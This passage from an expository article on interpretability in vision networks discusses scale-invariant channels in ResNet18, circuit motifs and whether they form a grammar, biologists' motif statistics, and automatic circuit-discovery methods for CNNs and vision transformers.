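A brain and a network can therefore differ in their distances without differing in what they can do. The mirror index is more reliable at its upper end. If a layer gives identical activations for mirrored views, then D(j, k) and D(j, n + 1 − k) are equal in any code, and the index is 1 as long as the distances vary. Intermediate values and comparisons with the brain are harder to interpret.

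### Two sizes of one feature in ResNet18

ResNet18 has a connection that InceptionV1 lacks. The network consists of blocks, and each block adds its input to the result of its own convolutions. For channel c, we can write this as

Post = ReLU(In + Pre),

where In is the channel's value on entering the block, Pre is what the block computes for that channel, and Post is the output. Researchers call this path around the convolutions a residual connection, and the sequence of sums that runs through the network the residual stream.

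The block's convolutions take in more of the surrounding image, so Pre can respond to a larger pattern than In. Longon (2025), in *Naturally Computed Scale Invariance in the Residual Stream of ResNet18*, looked for channels where In and Pre detect the same feature at different sizes. If the small version activates In and the large version activates Pre, their sum responds to both versions.

Longon used feature visualization to create an image A that strongly activates In and an image B that strongly activates Pre. A channel had to meet two criteria:

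- Pre(enlarged A) > ReLU(Pre(A)), where enlarging means cutting out the central half of the image in each direction and stretching it to the original size.
- 2/3 < Post(A) / Post(B) < 3/2.

The first criterion is that the block responds more strongly to the input's preferred pattern when the pattern is larger. The second is that the output responds about equally to the two preferred images. Some invented values illustrate a channel that meets both criteria.

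| Image | In | Pre | Post |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, the small pattern | 3 | −0.5 | 2.5 |
| A, enlarged | 0.5 | 2 | 2.5 |
| B, the large pattern | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Enlarging A raises Pre from −0.5 to 2, and the ratio of the outputs is 2.5/3, or about 0.83.

In the seven blocks that Longon examined, 77 channels passed.

| Block | Channels that passed | Share of the block |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 6 | 9.4% |
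| 2.0 | 2 | 1.5% |
| 2.1 | 23 | 18% |
| 3.1 | 46 | 18% |
| 3.0, 4.0, 4.1 | 0 | 0% |

They included detectors of cylinders at a particular angle, a spotted texture and a complex curve. In and Pre were most activated by entirely different photographs, but the photographs that most activated Post often included some from both sets, as we would expect if the channel merges two cases.

The criteria are fairly loose. Any increase in Pre, however small, satisfies the first, and the second compares only two images. A channel that responds to small and large spots but hardly at all to medium ones could therefore pass without being scale-invariant. Longon also doesn't report how many channels would pass by chance. One could estimate this by pairing the In of one channel with the Pre of another.

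An earlier version of the study, *Interpreting the Residual Stream of ResNet18* (Longon, 2024), required as a third criterion that shrinking B make In respond more strongly. Longon repeated those tests with the photographs that most activated each channel. Only 23 channels in the network passed with both optimized images and photographs, including nine in block 2.1 and nine in block 3.1. Even with the extra criterion, Longon expected some false positives.

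### Removing the scale-invariant channels

If these channels help the network recognize objects at different sizes, removing them should do more harm when the size changes. Longon tested this by fixing the selected channels of block 2.1 or block 3.1 at their average values. For comparison, Longon did the same to an equal number of channels chosen at random from those that had not passed the criteria. The test images were ImageNet photographs, either at their normal size or enlarged by cropping 10% to 50% off their width and height.

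The result was the ratio

accuracy without the selected channels / accuracy without the random channels.

The ratio was slightly lower for enlarged images than for normal ones at every level of enlargement in both blocks. This was consistent across ten random sets of channels for each block. The ratio would have stayed the same if the selected channels were no more important for enlarged images than for normal ones.

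The selected channels might simply be more useful in general. To control for this, Longon used only random sets in block 2.1 that lowered accuracy at the normal size more than the selected channels did. Such sets were rare in block 3.1, so Longon also accepted sets there that left accuracy up to 1% higher than the selected channels did.

This precaution could produce part of the effect. A random set chosen for doing unusual damage to normal images will probably do somewhat less unusual damage to enlarged ones. The denominator of the ratio would then be relatively high for enlarged images, so the ratio would fall even if scale invariance played no role. Choosing the random sets on one enlargement and testing them on others would show how large this bias is. The experiment only enlarged the images, so we can't tell from it whether the channels help with small or distant objects.

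### Comparison with learned unions

The mergers in the three networks are similar in outcome but differ in how they work.

| | Dog heads in InceptionV1 | Mirror views in AlexNet | Sizes in ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the step merges | Left-facing and right-facing detectors | One channel's responses at different positions | A small and a large version of a feature |
| Weights of the merging step | Learned | Learned, but a fixed average works about as well | Fixed, because the block always adds In and Pre |
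| Competition between the cases | Negative weights between the pathways | Not tested | Mixed evidence |

The merging step is fixed, but training still shapes the rest of the circuit. In ResNet18, channel c of the input can only join channel c of the block's result, so training has to place the small and large versions in the same channel and set how strongly each contributes. Longon found in the earlier version that many channels don't mix the input with the block's result. In some, the input passes through almost unchanged, and in others the block's result replaces it. Longon likens the mixed channels to an OR gate, which is also how a union over cases behaves.

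InceptionV1 has no such shortcut. To merge a small circle from one layer with a large one from the next, it would first have to copy the small circle forward. ResNet18's residual connection does this without learned weights, which may make unions over size easier to learn. Longon suggests training otherwise identical networks with and without the connection to test this.

Competition is the part of the motif with the least support outside InceptionV1. An average over positions can't make one view suppress another, because all its weights are positive. In the nose example, two opposite profiles in one picture would give an average of 0.4 instead of 0.2. AlexNet's fully connected weights can be negative, so its response to two profiles could be lower than this, but Farzmahdi and colleagues tested only one object at a time.

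In ResNet18, the sizes would compete if the block responded negatively to the small pattern, as in the invented example, where Pre lowers the output from 3 to 2.5. Longon often found such negative responses. If they served to erase the input's feature, they should be stronger in channels where the block's result replaces the input than in channels where the input passes through. They were stronger in blocks 2.1 and 3.1, but many channels where the input passes through had negative responses too. With ordinary photographs, the expected difference appeared only in block 3.1. Longon concludes that the evidence for inhibition is conflicting.

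The weights could also show whether the two sizes in a ResNet18 channel belong to one feature. If ResNet18 builds them the way InceptionV1 builds its small and large circles, the weights behind In and Pre should match apart from the difference in size. Longon proposes this kind of circuit analysis as a more definitive test than the two criteria, but has not carried it out.

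## Whether the motifs amount to a grammar

A few operations recur in the circuits of InceptionV1, AlexNet and ResNet18. The networks split a signal into copies, merge copies, suppress competitors or spread a feature over several neurons.

| Circuit | Operation | Depth | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite edges | Merges two polarities | conv2d0 to conv2d1 | Weights; opposite filters measured in AlexNet |
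| Texture borders | Splits two signals into rotated detectors | conv2d2 to mixed3a | Weights, drawn patterns, other networks |
| Black-and-white regions | Suppresses the unit when any colour appears | conv2d2 to mixed3a | Weights |
| Curves | Keeps rotated copies, suppresses opposites | mixed3a to mixed3b | Weights, drawn arcs, a hand-written copy |
| Circles | Combines rotated curves | conv2d2 to mixed4a | Weights |
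| Dog heads | Keeps mirrored copies apart, then merges them | mixed3b to mixed4c | Weights; one removal, reported in a talk |
| Cars | Spreads one feature over dog neurons | mixed4c to mixed4d | Weights |
| Mirror views (AlexNet) | Merges responses at different positions | Last convolutional to first fully connected layer | Responses; networks trained with different labels |
| Sizes (ResNet18) | Merges a small and a large version | Blocks 1.1 to 3.1 | Responses; removal of selected channels |

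The InceptionV1 circuits in the table all use weighted sums and ReLUs, but they differ in the signs and positions of the weights and in what the inputs detect. Two positive weights into one unit can form a union, combine parts or make two unrelated features share a neuron. The car circuit differs from the others because it concerns where the network stores a feature rather than what it computes. The evidence also gets weaker with depth, from a working copy of the curve circuit to a single reported removal for dog heads.

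Olah and colleagues expected that motifs might eventually matter more than individual circuits. For that to happen, motifs would have to work somewhat like a grammar, which lets people analyse sentences that nobody has analysed before. A usable grammar of circuits would need:

- a fixed list of patterns with definitions
- rules for combining them
- criteria by which two readers assign the same label to the same circuit
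- coverage of most of a network
- predictions that can fail.

### The list of patterns

The glossary of *Zoom In* defines a motif by example, so its list of motifs is open-ended. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) gives a stricter list for language models, describing circuits as combinations of three gates. An AND gate needs all its inputs, an OR gate needs only one, and in an ADDER each input contributes separately.

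The paper also describes which experiments can detect each gate. In "noising", researchers run the network on a normal input but give one component the activation it would have for a corrupted input. In "denoising", they run the network on the corrupted input and restore one component's normal activation.

| Gate | Noising one input | Denoising one input |
|---|---|---|
| AND | Output fails | No effect |
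| OR | No effect | Output returns |
| ADDER | Output falls | Output partly returns |

Two people could label a connection by running both the corruption and restoration experiments, but for image circuits the results would depend on the image. The pose-invariant dog head detector should be a clear OR gate, but a photograph of one left-facing head activates only the left-facing pathway. Corrupting that pathway turns the unit off and restoring it turns the unit on, so the unit looks like an ADDER with one input. It could behave like an OR gate only if both pathways were active at the same place, and strong inhibition would then make it more like XOR, which is not one of the listed gates.

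The simplified circle detector described earlier is an ADDER if its constant b is 0 and an AND gate if b is −3. The published diagrams don't show b, so they don't distinguish between the two.

### Rules for combining them

Olah and colleagues' classification of equivariant circuits comes closest to a set of rules. A circuit can turn features unaffected by a transformation into a family of transformed copies, turn one family into another, or turn a family into a feature unaffected by the transformation. The classification applies to one transformation at a time. For example, the circuit from colour contrast detectors to line detectors preserves orientation but discards hue.

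This classification doesn't restrict the order of the steps. Families and unoriented features can each follow either type, so we can't infer the type of feature in the next layer from the type in the current one.

The symmetry equation behind the classification does restrict the weights, however. If an earlier feature a has no orientation, its weight grid to a later feature b only has to rotate to give its grid to the rotated copy T(b). Rotation leaves the centre of the grid where it is, so

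W(a→b)(0) = W(a→T(b))(0).

An unoriented feature must have the same central weight to every rotated copy of a feature in the next layer. A 1×1 filter has only a central weight, so it cannot create oriented detectors from unoriented inputs. Conv2d1 fits this rule, because its filters are 1×1 and its complex Gabor units get their orientation from the previous layer. But the rule follows from geometry, so no network could break it, and an apparent exception would mean that someone had misjudged one of the features.

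A more interesting candidate for a rule is a three-step sequence in which the network creates copies, inhibition keeps them apart, and a later unit merges them.

| | Copies created | Kept apart by inhibition | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curves | From oriented edge filters and lines | Opposite curves, mixed3a to mixed3b | Circles in mixed4a |
| Dog heads | Not traced | Left and right, over several layers | Mixed4c |
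| Texture borders | Mixed3a | Not shown | Opposite sides, in a boundary detector in mixed3b |
| Borders between colour and black-and-white | From signals with little orientation | Not shown | Centre-surround units |
| Opposite edges | First-layer filters | Unnecessary | Conv2d1 |

Only the curves show all three steps. Opposite edges don't need the second because their filters compute ReLU(g) and ReLU(−g), which are never both positive at the same position. Left-facing and right-facing head detectors can fire together, since both respond to fur and eyes. A better rule might be that copies inhibit each other only if the same part of an image can activate both. Someone could test this by measuring how often two copies fire together and comparing that with the weights between them and their successors.

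Without such a test, the sequence only summarizes a few circuits. A grammar also excludes some combinations, and nobody has identified a sequence of motifs that networks could learn but don't.

### Whether two readers would agree

Even the researchers who introduced the motifs classified one circuit in two ways. In March 2020, Olah and colleagues used the dog-head circuit as their example of unioning over cases. That December, they listed its last step among the circuits that lead from equivariant to invariant features. Both descriptions are reasonable, but anyone counting motifs would have to choose one or count the circuit twice.

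The double curve detector, mixed3b:359, could be a union or a case of superposition, depending on whether later units treat its two curves alike.

*Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) uses "motif" more broadly, for similar features and circuits that recur across tasks and models. By that definition, curve detectors found in both AlexNet and InceptionV1 are a motif. In *Zoom In*, the word refers to the more abstract pattern that curve detectors share with colour detectors.

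No published study appears to have measured how often two people give a circuit the same label. This would be easy to do with Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

Here p_o is the observed rate of agreement and p_e is the rate expected by chance. Suppose two readers decide whether each of 100 units is a union, each says yes to 70, and they agree on 80. They would agree on 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the units by chance, so κ = (0.80 − 0.58)/0.42, or about 0.52, which is moderate agreement despite the raw rate of 80%. The readers would need to see randomly chosen units, because their agreement on the published examples would mostly reflect what they had read in the articles.

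### Coverage and predictions

Olah estimated that the group understood about 80% of the neurons in early vision, but a neuron can have a clear meaning without belonging to any known motif. The published circuits contain few of the network's connections. There are 24,576 weight grids from the 256 channels of mixed3a to the 96 outputs of mixed3b's 5×5 branch, and the diagram of the four curve detectors shows 16 of them, less than 0.1%.

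This comparison is unfair to the motifs because a few strong connections can have most of the effect. A better measure would be the share of total absolute attribution, summed over many photographs, that passes through connections with a motif label. Nobody seems to have reported this figure. Partial coverage is common in the field, and Kowalska and Kwaśnicka say most current work deals with fragments of the larger task of reverse-engineering a network.

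The motifs do better on predictions. Olah and colleagues argue that claims about circuits are falsifiable, because anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what changing its weights will do. The hand-written network in *Curve Circuits* met a demanding version of this test, and the network with compulsory rotated copies learned many of the expected families. Both successes concern equivariance, however. Olah and colleagues promised to test the dog-head union by editing its weights, but that test remains unpublished.

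Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) ask for more in *Position*, a paper on what a science of AI would require. They argue that most mechanistic interpretability describes a trained network, often just one, without explaining why training produced its mechanisms. They think a scientific theory should predict a network's properties from its training setup, ideally before training begins. Barez and colleagues likewise report calls for the field's claims to be falsifiable and reproducible.

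The experiment on mirrored digits comes closest to this standard, since the labels determined whether a network treated mirror images alike, but the researchers didn't trace the wiring. A possible prediction about the motif itself is that an InceptionV1 trained only on photographs of left-facing animals should not develop a right-facing pathway, if the two pathways reflect two cases in the training data.

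### Objections to the motifs

The most obvious worry is selection, because Olah and colleagues chose the neurons in their curve and hue diagrams for clean weights, and readers can't tell how many messier circuits they passed over. The best evidence for the curve detectors and their wiring comes from the hand-written detector and Gorton's group crosscoder, so it doesn't depend on those diagrams. But that evidence covers only equivariance in early layers. For unions and superposition, most of the evidence in InceptionV1 comes from the chosen examples.

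Olah and colleagues wrote in 2020 that they had "anecdotal" evidence that the same features form in different networks. They said a rigorous case for similar circuits would require finding matching features in several layers of many models, then showing that the same weights connect them. The work on AlexNet and ResNet18 shows similar invariances but does not show matching weights.

Many small weights remain unexplained even in well-studied circuits, and together they could outweigh the large ones. Suppose a unit has one labelled input with weight 1 and activation 1, and 250 others with weight 0.02 and activation 0.5. If all the small weights are positive, they contribute 250 · 0.02 · 0.5 = 2.5, compared with 1 from the labelled input. If their signs are random, they mostly cancel, and the typical total is about 0.01 · √250, or 0.16.

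The hand-written curve detector suggests that the small weights aren't essential for recognizing clean arcs, but the original detector tolerates a wider range of colours and textures, and some of the small weights might contribute to that. Adding up their contributions on ordinary photographs would show how much they matter.

A deeper objection is that neurons are the wrong unit. If features are spread over many neurons, a motif between neurons may be a by-product of how the network stores features. Olah and colleagues allow features to be directions, so one can redraw a circuit with the features from a sparse autoencoder. But Biderman and colleagues point to evidence that sparse autoencoders with different random starting values can learn different features, so these units are uncertain too. A convincing motif should appear in both the neuron circuit and the redrawn one. Bozoukov's left-facing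 and right-facing features, which lead to a common animal feature, are a promising example, although nobody has measured their weights.

The three motifs depend on this choice to different degrees. Equivariance can remain after a change of units, since a family of neurons and a continuous loop of activations can express the same symmetry. Superposition is defined by the mismatch between features and neurons, so it doesn't appear in a diagram that shows only features.

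Finally, no one appears to have counted how often each motif occurs in a vision model. Finding a pattern repeatedly shows that it exists, but not that it is common or more frequent than expected by chance. Biologists have a standard test for the last of these.

### How biologists test for motifs

Milo and colleagues introduced the test in 2002. It treats a network as points joined by arrows and usually ignores what the points do. Researchers count how often a small pattern occurs in the real network, count it again in many randomized networks, and calculate

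z = (N_real − mean of N_random) / (standard deviation of N_random).

If a pattern occurs 50 times in the real network and an average of 30 times in random ones, with a standard deviation of 5, its z-score is 4. *Characterization of complex networks* describes the procedure as using random networks in which each point keeps the number of connections it has in the real one. A pattern usually counts as a motif if the probability of finding it at least as often in a random network is below 0.01.

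One well-known pattern is the feed-forward loop, in which A affects B and both affect C. *Graph and Network Theory in Physics* (2013) lists it as a motif of gene regulation, networks of neurons and electronic circuits. It can't occur between the main layers of InceptionV1, because the arrow from A to C would have to skip B's layer. So the architecture limits which patterns are possible, even before training.

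Zambra, Testolin and Maritan (2019), in *Emergence of Network Motifs in Deep Neural Networks*, applied the test to an artificial network with layers of 31, 20, 10 and 4 units. They trained it to sort two kinds of synthetic data into four classes. Two four-unit patterns were especially common under all three methods of setting the initial weights. But the choice of method strongly influenced the final patterns, so some of what the test detects may come from the initial weights.

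Zahn, Daniel and Kutz (2024) ran a larger study in *Motif distribution and function of sparse deep neural networks*. They trained 350 networks to calculate the forces that control a simulated hawkmoth's flight, then repeatedly removed weights and retrained the networks. They compared each one with 1,000 random networks that had the same number of neurons and connections in every layer. After they had removed 98% of the weights, the frequency of every pattern they examined was on average more than about ten standard deviations above or below its frequency in the random networks. Chains were rarer than expected, and the other patterns were more common. The 350 networks also resembled each other, although each started from different random weights.

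Some of these scores are less decisive than they look because they have a simple explanation. In the simplest converging pattern, two connections meet at one neuron. A neuron with n incoming connections has n(n − 1)/2 of these patterns, so the total depends only on how the connections are distributed among the neurons.

| Connections per neuron | Converging patterns |
|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2, 2 | 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4 |
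| 4, 2, 1, 1 | 6 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 7 |

If the random networks preserved each neuron's number of incoming and outgoing connections, they would all contain exactly as many converging patterns as the real one, and z would be undefined because its numerator and denominator would both be zero. The high scores therefore show that connections gather at certain neurons, but not necessarily that the network uses converging pairs as building blocks. The number of three-neuron chains would also be fixed, because the number passing through a neuron is its incoming connections multiplied by its outgoing ones. Larger patterns, such as two neurons that both connect to the same two later neurons, could still be more or less common in the real network than in the random ones.

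*Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks* (2026) shows that the choice of random network matters in practice. The study compared models of the fly's visual system that used the real wiring with models that used random graphs. The real wiring initially appeared to offer an advantage, but this result changed substantially when the researchers corrected an unequal starting point and used random graphs that preserved each neuron's number of connections.

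### Applying the test to features

No published study appears to have applied the test to features in a vision model. *GraDE* (2026) searches for frequent patterns in neural architectures, but these are graphs of operations that engineers designed, not of features such as curve or dog-head detectors.

One obstacle is that almost every channel in InceptionV1 has a nonzero weight to the channels in the layers it feeds. A graph that contains every possible connection has the same number of each pattern as its randomized versions. Zahn and colleagues found low scores in nearly complete networks for this reason. Researchers could keep only the strong weights, but the result would depend on the cutoff they chose.

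A greater obstacle is that the motifs depend on what the features mean. Under the biologists' count, a union and a polysemantic neuron would be the same pattern, so a test applied to features would have to randomize the labels as well as the connections.

This is fairly simple for equivariance. One could measure how closely the weights between two families follow the symmetry equation, then shuffle the order of the later detectors and measure again. The shuffle leaves each detector's weights intact, much as biologists preserve each point's number of connections when they randomize a network.

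The four-detector diagram is too small for this test. Four later detectors can be ordered in 24 ways, and four of those orders preserve the regular pattern, because rotating the whole family by a quarter turn leaves the pattern unchanged. Even a perfect circuit would therefore match 4/24, or 17%, of the shuffled versions, far above the usual threshold of 1%. Two regular families of ten would work much better, because only 10 of the 3,628,800 possible orders would preserve the pattern.

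Unions are harder to test because researchers first have to decide which features are versions of the same thing. They could identify left-facing and right-facing features with a method that doesn't use later layers, then check whether these pairs connect to a common unit more often than other pairs of equally active features. This would also measure how often the motif occurs, which researchers could compare between networks.

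### What automatic circuit discovery delivers

Automatic methods could supply enough circuits for such counts. Three recent methods for vision models find circuits without researchers having to inspect every weight.

Kwon, Lee and Choi, in *Granular Concept Circuits* (2025), start from one image and select the neurons whose activation for it ranks in the top 1% across all images. From each of these, they work forward through the network, setting a neuron to zero and recording which neurons in the next layer become less active. They keep a connection if the drop in activity is large enough and the images that most activate the two neurons overlap enough. An image of a scoreboard produced 17 circuits, including ones for flags, a clock and the sky.

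To test the circuits, they removed their neurons and measured the network's output score, averaged over 100 randomly selected ImageNet images. For comparison, they removed equal numbers of neurons chosen either at random or from outside the circuits.

| Network | Intact | Circuits removed | Random neurons removed | Neurons outside removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 17.17 | 6.41 | 15.66 | 16.12 |
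| ResNet101 | 17.46 | 6.18 | 13.80 | 14.58 |
| VGG19 | 20.94 | 12.93 | 19.03 | 19.93 |
| MobileNetV3 | 17.34 | 12.95 | 15.01 | 15.88 |

The circuits clearly contain important neurons. But the method starts from unusually active ones, so removing equally active neurons from elsewhere would be a fairer comparison. In a survey of 33 people, more than 90% found the connections appropriate, which supports the interpretation of the circuits but doesn't test how the network uses them.

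The method can't find inhibition, because Kwon and colleagues replace negative effects with zero. Its second criterion also makes unions harder to find. If the images that most activate a pose-invariant unit are half left-facing and half right-facing, at most half of a left-facing unit's top images can be among them. Connections between units that detect nearly the same thing meet the criterion more easily.

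Changing a few example images can change the circuit a method finds. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by running an existing method on 1,000 random subsets of the examples. Each subset leaves out each image with 60% probability. A channel enters the final circuit only if the method selects it in more than about 95% of the runs.

The procedure comes with a guarantee. With 99.9% confidence, decisions about the channels that pass stay the same after up to r changes to the example set, where

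r = ⌊ log(1.5 − τ) / log p ⌋.

Here p is the probability of leaving out an image, τ is the required consistency, and the brackets mean rounding down. With p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, the fraction is 1.17, so the guarantee covers one added, removed or replaced image. Other settings allow more changes.

For ResNet-101 on ImageNet, the certified circuits contained 34% of the channels on average, compared with 70% for ordinary circuits. They correctly classified 95% of the images of their own class, while the ordinary circuits scored 83% and the complete network 78%. A circuit can score higher than the complete network because the test uses only images of the circuit's own class. For example, a circuit that labeled every image a crocodile would score 100% on the crocodile class. The results therefore show that the channels are sufficient to recognize the class, but not that they can distinguish it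 from others.

The third method, in *Seeing Through Circuits*, finds connections in vision transformers. Its nodes are attention heads, which move information between parts of the image, and multilayer perceptron (MLP) blocks, which process each part separately. The researchers copy each photograph, erase the object from the copy and fill in the background. One connection at a time, they then replace the value it carries for the original photograph with its value for the edited copy. If the score of the correct class hardly changes, they drop the connection from the circuit.

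On ViT-B, a vision transformer, the circuits kept fewer than 10% of the connections and nearly all the accuracy on their class. They were about ten times smaller than equally accurate circuits from the best competing method. The researchers also found circuits for an attack in which misleading text on an image changes the answer of OpenCLIP, a model that matches images with text. Weakening the text signal in these circuits reduced the attack's success rate from 39.1% to 2.8% for large text, while accuracy on clean images fell from 57.0% to 55.8%.

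All three methods produce subgraphs without motif labels. *Certified Circuits* identifies the channels that matter for a class, but not whether they excite or inhibit each other. *Seeing Through Circuits* identifies connections, but a single node can be an MLP block with thousands of neurons, so a union over cases could happen entirely inside it. The paper uses "union" in a different sense, for a combined set of connections from class circuits that can distinguish two classes.

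The transformer study comes close to a motif in its discussion of repeated runs. Circuits for the same class from different samples of images had a Jaccard similarity (the number of shared connections divided by the number found in at least one of the two circuits) of 0.6 to 0.8. Two circuits of equal size would therefore share about 75% to 89% of their connections. The researchers attribute the differences to redundancy, in which several connections can do the same job, as in an OR gate.

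*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* shows why this redundancy could hide motifs. The smallest circuit that preserves a network's behaviour needs only one input to each OR gate, so a search for small circuits will tend to discard the others. The left-facing and right-facing pathways should both survive if the examples include heads facing each way, because each pathway is necessary for some of the images. If all the heads face left, the search could return only one pathway and miss the union.
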